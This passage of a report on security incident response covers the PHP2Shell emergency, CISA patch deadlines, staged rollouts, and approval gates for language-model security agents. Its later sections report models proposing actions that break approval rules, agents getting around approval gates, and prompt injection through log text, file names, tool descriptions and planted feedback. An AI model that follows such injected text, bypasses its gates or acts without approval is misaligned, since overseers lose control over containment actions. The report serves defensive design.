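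CrowdStrike has corrected the program and the check, and it now tests content files on computers before release. It also sends them out in stages and lets customers choose when and where to receive them. In 2025, Microsoft began requiring security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually and watch for problems. It has also been working with them to move their software out of the kernel, so that a similar crash would not stop Windows.

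### The PHP emergency of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites run the programming language PHP on their servers. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in.

Slow approval had already contributed to the problem. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an outside audit had found signs of one flaw in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because each option might break other software or slow it down. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to break in, so work on the fix stalled repeatedly. In August 2026, the security company Calif showed that it could be done.

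The maintainers gave the fix to large web hosts and distributors in advance and planned to publish it for everyone else in late October, but the secret came out shortly before then.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaws. |
| 19–20 October | Rumors spread, and a video that Calif published by mistake circulates. PHP warns users to prepare. |
| 20 October, 21:57 UTC | A decoy server records what looks like an attempt to use one of the flaws. |
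| 21 October | PHP publishes the fix a day earlier than planned. |
| 25 October | By this date, several experts have found ways to exploit the flaws. |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. |
| 23 November | SecurityWeek reports a further flaw that reopens the same route of attack. |

The attempt on 20 October came about 16 hours before the fix, according to OffSeq's report on its decoys, *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Experts cited in Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) expected AI to let most attackers do this in under an hour.

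Many organizations took their websites offline while they waited. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) reports that the Dutch government took down several services, including DigiD. The Netherlands' national cyber-security center also temporarily withdrew its own website. Like isolation, these shutdowns interrupted a healthy service to keep attackers out and were easy to reverse.

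The mass break-ins that people feared did not happen that week. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that decoys run by a laboratory in Delft had received more than 50,000 attempted attacks by the morning of 26 October. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, but he had deliberately set them up to make the attack easier. Two large security companies withdrew claims of successful attacks on real organizations.

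Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted by hurrying to patch. With hindsight, most organizations could have spent a day testing the fix, but they could not have known that on 21 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, notes that Amazon saw some exploitation before the fix was public. He thinks that the early distribution to large hosts helped, and that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit.

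Waiting for a weekly board meeting and then a monthly maintenance window would have been far more dangerous than waiting a day. The security company Trail of Bits had developed, but not released, an attack that its chief executive said worked reliably on ordinary servers. Anyone else who developed a similar attack could have used it on every server still waiting for the patch.

After six days, operators had patched more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services, or about 24%, according to a Censys count cited in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). Automatic installation could have raised that number, but it would not have reached every system because PHP no longer issues fixes for version 8.1 and older. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

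### CISA's four questions

An organization that can't rush every patch needs a rule for choosing. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive to US civilian agencies issued on 10 June, sets deadlines based on four questions:

- **Exposure:** Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
- **Known exploitation:** Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, known as KEV?
- **Automation:** Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
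- **Impact:** Does the attacker gain total control or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into eight rows.

| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if on the KEV list | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
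| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The forensic check looks for signs that an attacker got in before the patch. The directive gives agencies until 7 December 2026 to start meeting these deadlines.

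On 21 October, for example, strangers could reach a public web server with the PHP flaws, and a successful attacker could run any code on it, so the impact was total. The flaws were not yet on the KEV list, and *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026) reports that CISA had not seen anyone exploit them. It was unclear whether attackers could reliably automate the attack, since no working method was public. The agency had three days to patch if they could and 14 if they could not.

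On Monday 26 October, CISA put the flaws on the list. The deadline for patching a public server then became three days, with a forensic check required, whether or not the attack could be automated. This matches CISA's order to agencies to patch by that Thursday. The deadline changed even more for a server that only staff could reach, falling from 60 days to three if the attack could be automated, or from the next major upgrade to 14 days if it could not.

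These deadlines are upper limits. CISA had already urged everyone on 21 October to patch immediately. An agency that relied only on the table could have read the automation question optimistically and waited two weeks.

### Can agencies meet the deadlines?

A three-day deadline rules out waiting for a weekly board meeting, because the average wait is longer than three days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also notes that the directive doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are using before CISA lists them.

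Agencies may also lack the answers they need. According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers on exploitation, automation and impact for every recorded flaw. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at only 45.8%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing ratings. If the figure is right, staff have to judge more than half of all flaws themselves, and the number of flaws has doubled.

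The forensic check may be harder than the patch. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) describes reporting on patches as simple by comparison. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, CISA advises agencies to save the contents of a machine's memory, which a restart would erase, before they install the patch. Software that patches and restarts a server as soon as a fix appears could therefore destroy evidence of an earlier intrusion. An automatic system should copy the memory first, at least on exposed servers.

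Action1, which sells patching software, complains in *CISA BOD 26-04* that 72 hours may instead be too long. That is true for some flaws, since attackers were trying to exploit the PHP flaws before there was a fix. But a shorter deadline for every flaw would force agencies to skip tests on patches for flaws that nobody is exploiting.

In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objects that the four questions ignore what an attacker could reach from the vulnerable machine. A flaw on a server that holds no powerful passwords and connects to little else matters less than the same flaw on one that controls sign-ins. Besides patching, an agency can reduce the danger by taking a machine off the internet, which may extend the patching deadline. This would have helped with the PHP flaws before CISA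 listed them, but once they were listed, it would not have extended the deadline if the attack was automatable.

### Installing on a few machines first

In a staged rollout, software installs an update on a few machines and continues to the rest only if those keep working. This delays the patch much less than waiting for a change approval board does.

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers. The software updates 10 of them, then 100, then 1,000, then the rest, monitoring each group for an hour before it starts the next. If nothing goes wrong, the last group receives the patch after three hours. If the patch crashes every computer that installs it, as Channel File 291 did, only the first 10 crash. CrowdStrike could have done the same across all its customers. If it had started with one computer in 1,000 and stopped there, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

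Testing a patch on a small first group of computers is likely to reveal only common faults. If a patch breaks one computer in 1,000, a group of 10 has about a 1% chance of including one that fails, and a group of 100 has about a 10% chance. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 computers. Choosing the group well helps more than making it slightly larger. Ten identical laptops in the IT department would not show whether the patch breaks the payment server, so the first group should include at least one machine of every important kind.

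Some faults also take longer than an hour to appear. A patch might slowly use up a server's memory, or break a program that runs only at the end of the month. Attackers can also delay the effects of malicious code. In 2020, they hid such code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which up to 18,000 customers installed. The code waited up to two weeks before doing anything, so the update would have passed the checks in a rollout with one-hour stages.

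### Stopping and going back

The software needs a rule for halting the rollout. It might stop if more than 2% of the computers in a group crash, run much more slowly or fail to report within 15 minutes. A missing report has to count as a failure because a crashed computer can't send one. This will cause some false halts, since laptops also stop reporting when people close them. Comparing the group with similar computers that have not received the patch makes the rule more reliable.

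Halting a rollout protects the computers that haven't installed the update, but it doesn't repair the ones that have already failed. Those need a rollback that works even when the computer won't start. Android phones and Chromebooks keep two copies of the operating system for this purpose. The device installs the update on the copy it isn't using, then restarts from that copy. If the updated copy fails to start, the device automatically returns to the old one.

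A company that runs virtual servers can save a copy of each one before patching it, then restore the copy if the patch causes problems. This works well for a server that only displays web pages. But restoring an old copy of a payment database would also erase the record of every payment made since the copy was saved. A company that has to roll back an urgent patch may also need to block the attack another way or take the server offline.

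Some patches can also take effect without a restart. Hotpatching changes a running program in memory so that it uses corrected instructions instead of the faulty ones. Microsoft offers this for some versions of Windows, with a restart planned only about every three months, and Linux has a similar feature. Hotpatching doesn't work for some patches, particularly those that change how a program arranges its data.

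Hotpatching avoids the interruption of a restart, which is one of the main reasons for a maintenance window. It doesn't prevent faulty patches, and without staging it could increase the damage they do. CrowdStrike's content files also took effect without a restart, which is partly why a faulty one reached so many computers in 78 minutes.

### What is left for a person to decide

When software automatically moves a patch from one group to the next, nobody approves the individual patch. People decide how the rollout works and handle the cases the software can't settle.

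| Question | With a change advisory board | With automatic promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch work? | The board judges from a test and a written request | The software measures results on the first machines |
| When does the next machine get it? | In the next maintenance window | When the previous group has passed |
| Which machines need special treatment? | The board decides for each request | Their owners decide beforehand |
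| What if the results are unclear? | The board asks for more tests | An engineer continues, waits or rolls back |

The last decision is an approval gate, but it is better than most approval gates for containment. Suppose three of 100 computers stop reporting after a patch. The software halts the rollout and sends the decision to an engineer, who can see which three failed and check whether they have something in common. Such requests are also rare. If the software handles 50 patches a month and halts two, the engineer has little reason to approve requests out of habit.

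The engineer still has to know how dangerous it is to wait. If the patch fixes a flaw that nobody is exploiting, the rollout can stay halted until Monday. If the flaw is on the KEV list and the server faces the internet, the engineer may have to continue and accept that a few computers will break. An intruder who controls some machines in the first group could even make them fail to keep the patch from reaching the others. The request should therefore show the flaw's deadline next to the failures.

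People also have to set the speed. A company might normally watch each group for a day, but shorten this to 15 minutes for an emergency like PHP2Shell. All 10,000 computers would then have the patch in under an hour, and a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's would still show up in the first group. Somebody has to declare the emergency, which requires a judgment about attackers that can't be made by measuring the patch. The company can make most of that judgment in advance by tying the faster schedule to CISA's list, but the PHP flaws were not yet on that list on 21 October.

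Some machines run software that has no patch to roll out. A company with a forgotten website on an old version of PHP had this problem. It could put a filter in front of the site, shut it down, or move it to a newer version of PHP, which might break it. The security team can explain the danger, but whoever depends on the website should decide whether the company can do without it.

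## Where must language-model agents stop for approval?

Playbooks and staged rollouts follow steps that people wrote beforehand. An agent built on a language model chooses each step during the incident, based on what it has found so far, so nobody knows in advance what the steps will be or how many there will be. A security team can therefore put approval gates on the agent's tools rather than on individual steps. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as searching the logs or isolating a computer.

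### Gates on tools

LimaCharlie's playbook for a password-stealing tool can only isolate or tag the computer. An agent that receives the same alert might look up who ran the program, find the same account signing in to three servers, and try to disable the account. That may be a better response than isolation, but the team didn't consider it when deciding which steps needed approval. If the tool that disables accounts always waits for a person's approval, the team doesn't have to predict every way an agent might come to use it.

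The gate also has to check the details of each call. A tool for blocking addresses may accept a single address or a range of thousands, and approval to isolate one computer shouldn't carry over to another.

Approval is hardest to enforce on tools that can do almost anything. An agent that can run any command on a computer can disconnect it from the network without calling the isolation tool, so requiring approval only for that tool would not prevent unapproved isolation. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, writes that newer systems give the agent a fixed list of functions, each with a set format. If the list has no function for disabling a firewall rule, the agent can't disable one. Vinay adds that a correctly formatted call can still be a mistake, because the agent may have misread the evidence.

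*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) tested an agent that is allowed only a few actions. It can pick from four prepared database queries, write one query of its own, and search text logs for keywords. After at most two rounds, it records a verdict on the alert. Its verdicts were significantly more accurate than those of the same models without this procedure. Because the agent has no containment tool, it can't take a server offline, though it can still mislead an analyst.

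For an agent with more power, a team could set the gates like this:

| Tool | Main danger | Where to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Search logs | Exposing private data | Nowhere, if the agent's account can only read |
| Close an alert | Nobody sees a real attack | Before closing serious alerts |
| Isolate a computer | Interrupting legitimate work | Where a playbook would stop for the same machine |
| Run any command | Almost anything | Every time, or leave the tool out |
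| Edit the exempt list or the agent's own permissions | Removing the other limits | Every time |

These gates work only if the agent has no way around them, such as the one that OpenAI's agents found through Artifactory.

### From summaries to agents that act

The security assistants of 2024 mostly produced text, such as summaries of alerts and explanations of malware reports. Vinay notes that these first-generation models couldn't query the logs or operate security tools. They needed no approval gate because an analyst had to carry out anything they suggested.

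Microsoft later added suggested actions, including containment, that an analyst could approve and carry out with one click. In 2025 the company introduced agents that work through alerts on their own. CRN's *Microsoft Debuts Security Copilot Agents* quotes Vasu Jakkal, a Microsoft vice president, as saying that without the agents "we cannot keep up with this tremendous volume of alerts".

Microsoft Perception, which became generally available in November 2026, coordinates teams of agents that look for weaknesses, investigate attacks and repair the damage. Microsoft (2026) justifies the system by pointing to the speed of attacks. A phishing campaign a year earlier took about 14 days, while a comparable recent one took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000.

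### What Microsoft's agents do without a click

Microsoft's products differ in how much they leave to a person, even when the actions are similar.

| Product | What it does alone | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing Triage Agent | Judges emails that employees report, and may close the incident | Reviewing its decisions |
| Vulnerability Remediation Agent | Prepares a group of computers for patching | Installing the patches |
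| Attack Investigation Agent, part of Perception | Reconstructs the attack and recommends a response, such as isolating a device | Approving critical actions |
| Vulnerability shielding | Restricts access to vulnerable machines during an attack | Installing the permanent patch |
| Automatic attack disruption | Isolates computers and disables accounts | Undoing the action |

Vulnerability shielding, which Microsoft announced on the same day it released Perception, also uses AI to choose its restrictions, and Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) describes it as on by default. Whether a person has to approve a restriction therefore depends partly on which Microsoft product proposes it. The difference has some justification, because Microsoft has measured the precision of attack disruption's detectors on real customers' data, while an agent that improvises its investigation has no such record for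 each kind of conclusion.

On Perception's product page, Microsoft promises approval before "critical" or "high-impact" actions but doesn't define either term. Isolating a payment server surely qualifies, but isolating an office laptop might not, and the threshold formula suggests it shouldn't. The United Nations University writes that such actions "can require" approval. That sounds like a setting, so customers should check how it is set before an incident. People can also reject a recommendation, suggest another or stop the agents' session. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* advises starting with narrow permissions and keeping human approval for anything that could affect production systems.

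In its documentation for six earlier agents, including the two at the top of the table, Microsoft stresses that none takes an action that can't be undone. Three of them, for example, change the status of an alert or incident, which a person can easily change back. But if an agent closes an alert about a real attack, people might not look at it again until the intruder has stolen passwords, and reopening the alert won't undo the theft. The effects of closing an alert can therefore be harder to reverse than those of isolating a laptop, even though closing an alert doesn't require human approval.

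### Scales of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed scales for how much an agent may do alone. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes five levels, from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 4, where the software is fully autonomous. It ties the levels to the person's role and to how far people can trust the software with a given task.

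Giving each tool its own autonomy level is more useful than giving the whole agent one. Perception's investigation agent, for example, can start work before an analyst opens the alert, which is near the top of an autonomy scale, but it stops before critical actions.

Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, do roughly this with three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Permission |
|---|---|---|
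| 1 | Querying EDR software, reading logs | Automatic |
| 2 | Quarantining a mailbox | Automatic, once a second agent has checked the reasoning |
| 3 | Disconnecting a computer, shutting down part of the network | A person must click |

The tiers are supposed to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, but an analyst can usually reconnect a computer in a few clicks, so disconnecting one belongs in the third tier only if the machine is very important. The tier then depends on the machine as well as the action. The design is also inconsistent, because Vallabhaneni and colleagues write elsewhere that the system can't make any infrastructure change without a person's approval, which leaves few actions for the second tier.

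In SENTINEL-RL, a program trained by trial and error uses a map of who has signed in where to choose what to investigate next. A separate language model explains the result to the analyst but doesn't choose the steps. The table shows median times over 100 trials.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Noticing an unusual burst of sign-ins | 2.31 |
| Retrieving and encoding the relevant part of the map | 0.13 |
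| Choosing a step | 0.04 |
| Checking the evidence | 0.07 |
| Writing the explanation | 3.78 |
| Total | 6.33 |

These 6.3 seconds end when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, although the paper's abstract describes them as a full cycle that includes human approval. If the analyst then takes a minute to decide, the cycle lasts 66 seconds and that decision takes up about 90% of it. The table also has no entry for querying EDR software or other outside sources, although the system must have evidence from at least two sources before it reaches a verdict.

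The software spends 60% of its time writing an explanation for the approver. For a pre-approved action, it could act after about 2.6 seconds and write the explanation afterwards.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues also describe a rollback script for every action and a trial run on a digital twin. The trial run should reveal, for example, that an action would quarantine the only working DNS server (the machine that looks up internet addresses). Both precautions are sensible, but the evaluation doesn't cover them.

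### SOCpilot: do models follow the approval rules?

Instructing an agent to ask before isolating anything is much easier than building an approval gate. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such instructions work, using 200 closed incidents from the SOC of an unnamed financial institution. Each incident was given to both OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

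The models had to choose from five actions: collecting evidence, isolating the computer, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address, and restoring the computer. Isolating or restoring the computer required approval. Each model planned every incident twice, once with the SOC's rules in its instructions and once without, for a total of 800 plans. The models could only propose actions, not carry them out.

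A checker program with fixed rules then went through every plan and removed any isolation or restoration that had no approval in the incident record.

| Who made the plan | Plans that broke a rule, without the rules in the instructions | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Including the rules helped GPT-5.2 slightly and made Claude more than twice as likely to break them. Barbieri and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that the models could return only a list of actions. This format had no way to show that a computer should be restored only after somebody approved, so the checker counted any such restoration as a violation. Newer models may do better, but a team would have to test each one with the team's own rules to find out.

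The checker removed 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Recall, the share of the analysts' own actions that also appeared in a model's plan, stayed at about 77% on average. The numbers of removed restorations and isolations exactly match the numbers of each that the models proposed and the analysts hadn't taken. Removing those couldn't have lowered recall, so the steady average is less impressive than it sounds.

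The analysts' plans broke no rules, but this was almost guaranteed because Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs and treated an isolation as approved if the analysts had recorded it as a task.

The published counts imply that the analysts isolated the computer in 191 of the 200 incidents. The models proposed isolation in 721 of 764 plans for those incidents and in 35 of 36 plans for the other nine, so they recommended it almost every time, whatever the incident. The checker could identify the 35 excess isolations only because the record showed what the analysts had eventually done, which would not be available during a live incident.

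During a live incident, that record doesn't exist yet, so the same checker would remove all 756 proposed isolations, including the 721 that the analysts agreed with. SOCpilot has another mode that sends such actions to a person instead, which is the better choice for containment. But that person would receive an isolation request for almost every incident, and about 95% of the requests would be right, so approval could easily become a formality.

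The models also failed to propose resetting administrator passwords in 515 of the 764 plans where the analysts had done so. An intruder who has such a password can keep using it from another machine after the first one is isolated. A separate test showed that the checker can insert a missing step if a rule requires it, but no rule in the main experiment required password resets.

SOCpilot is strong evidence against relying on instructions alone. It also shows that a simple program can enforce an approval rule consistently, but not that the program can distinguish a good isolation from a bad one.

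### What practitioners think

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 SOC workers at 17 organizations, mostly in Western Europe. The interviewees, all of whom had used language models, were seven analysts, nine engineers, three specialists who attack their own organizations as a test, and six managers or security chiefs. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so some opinions concern models that are now old.

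Two of the analysts disagreed about automated response. One, who works for a company that runs security for other organizations, thought automated actions were too risky. The other, who works in-house, thought delay was the greater risk: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator could unlock it the next day.

Their jobs may explain part of the disagreement. When a security provider wrongly locks an account, the mistake affects a paying customer, and the provider may not know what the account does. The in-house analyst's argument works well for one employee's account, but badly for a service account that processes payments or when a third of the staff are locked out at once.

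The security chiefs tended to see automation as unavoidable because of the number of alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model to automate parts of incident response, including judging alerts about sign-ins from two distant places.

Most of the 25 participants wanted a person to check a model's output before it takes effect, but they doubted that people would keep doing so. They rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks, ahead of made-up answers and leaked data. A SOC manager said that when the tool works, "they skip the review, because it's easier", and then they skip it again. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output themselves.

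A majority also thought that models should lean toward false positives and leave the final decision to people. That is reasonable for alerts, but it would lead an agent that contains computers without approval to isolate more of them by mistake, and an agent that asks first to send more requests. The same manager had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large, encrypted and sent in the middle of the night. An agent with an isolation tool might have disconnected the backup server every night until somebody corrected it.

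### Hostile text in logs and emails

An agent that investigates an attack has to read text that the attacker wrote. This includes emails, but attackers can also choose the file names, web addresses, and browser names (user-agent strings) that end up in logs.

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it should examine as text, so an agent may treat untrusted content as directions. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this weakness "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*. Attackers can exploit it through prompt injection. For example, an intruder might name a file "maintenance-approved-close-this-alert", and an agent may follow the name as an instruction, though an analyst would probably find it suspicious.

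Canale's simulated attacker got alerts closed using only cover stories, without putting any orders in the text. Training a model to ignore orders in its data wouldn't help much against a plausible lie.

Hostile text can also reach an agent through less obvious routes, such as tool descriptions and stored feedback. Microsoft has warned, TechRepublic reports, that someone who tampers with the descriptions an agent uses to learn what each tool does can lead an authorized agent to disclose data through tool calls that look legitimate. Some agents also remember feedback from analysts. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an analyst tells the phishing agent not to flag emails from a particular training company unless they link to malware. An attacker who could plant such a note would affect every later decision, so Microsoft lets administrators choose who may give the agent feedback and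 edit or delete what it has stored.

A check outside the model helps because the attacker's text can't influence it. Suppose an attacker plants a log entry that leads an agent to try to isolate every domain controller. A program that compares each call with the exempt list will block the attempt, whatever reasons the agent gives. The program must get its facts from a source the attacker can't edit, such as the organization's list of machines. It must also get approvals directly from the approval system. If it relies on the agent to report them, an attacker can use an email to trick the agent into reporting that a manager agreed.

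Microsoft sells a different kind of outside check. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that Defender can examine the instructions, tool calls and tool results of certain agents, block risky actions and raise alerts. This can catch attacks that no fixed rule covers. But it has to estimate which actions are risky, so it will presumably have false positives and misses like any other detector.

Neither kind of check helps if the hostile text leads the agent to do nothing, because there is no tool call to block. The team can reduce this risk by treating closing an alert as an action with its own rule. For instance, the agent might be allowed to close junk mail reports without approval, but never alerts about stolen passwords. If the agent stops investigating, the alert should stay open and a timer should send it to a person.

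An outside check also can't detect that an agent is isolating the wrong laptop if the rules allow the agent to isolate laptops. A containment cap limits the damage in that case, as it does when an attacker deliberately triggers ordinary containment software.

### A person, fixed rules or a second model

A third option is to have another language model review the agent's proposal. One engineer in the interviews described a setup in which one agent points out another's mistakes, and SENTINEL-RL has a similar critic.

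| | Person | Fixed rules | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Minutes, or hours at night | A fraction of a second | Usually seconds |
| Best at catching | Conflicts with how the business works | Anything the team can define exactly | Conclusions that the evidence doesn't support |
| Likely to miss | Convincing mistakes, especially when tired | Situations nobody wrote a rule for | Mistakes that both models make |
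| Effect of hostile text | May be misled | None, if the facts come from trusted sources | May be misled by the same text |
| Same answer every time? | No | Yes | Not reliably |

Barbieri and colleagues chose fixed rules over a second model because rules give repeatable answers and leave a record of which rule applied. They didn't test a second model, so SOCpilot can't show which approach would have caught more bad plans.

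A second model helps more when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose an agent proposes 100 isolations and 70 are right. A second model that rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones passes 63 right and 6 wrong. About 91% of the remaining proposals are then right, which is roughly the threshold for isolating the payment server without waiting for a perfect approver. If the second model shares most of the first one's mistakes and rejects only 20% of the wrong proposals, it passes 24 wrong ones, and about 72% of the remaining proposals are right.

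Using a reviewer model from another company may make the mistakes more varied, but both models still read the same misleading log. Giving the reviewer different information probably helps more. The reviewer could see the proposed action, the machine's role and the results of fresh queries, but not the first agent's explanation or any text that an outsider could have written. Vinay warns that when agents review each other, an error can spread faster once a second agent has endorsed it.

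The three checks work best in a fixed order. The rules come first and block anything forbidden, such as a twenty-first isolation in an hour. The second model can then reject a proposal or send it to a person, but it can't approve anything the rules reserve for a person, so an attacker who fools both models still can't get past the rules. The approver sees fewer requests, and each one should show the exact tool call as well as the agent's description of it.

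Each check also needs its own test. If a team measures only the total number of bad isolations that get through, good rules can keep that number low even when the second model agrees with everything. The team can test the second model as it would test its analysts, by planting wrong proposals that break no rule and counting how many the model rejects.
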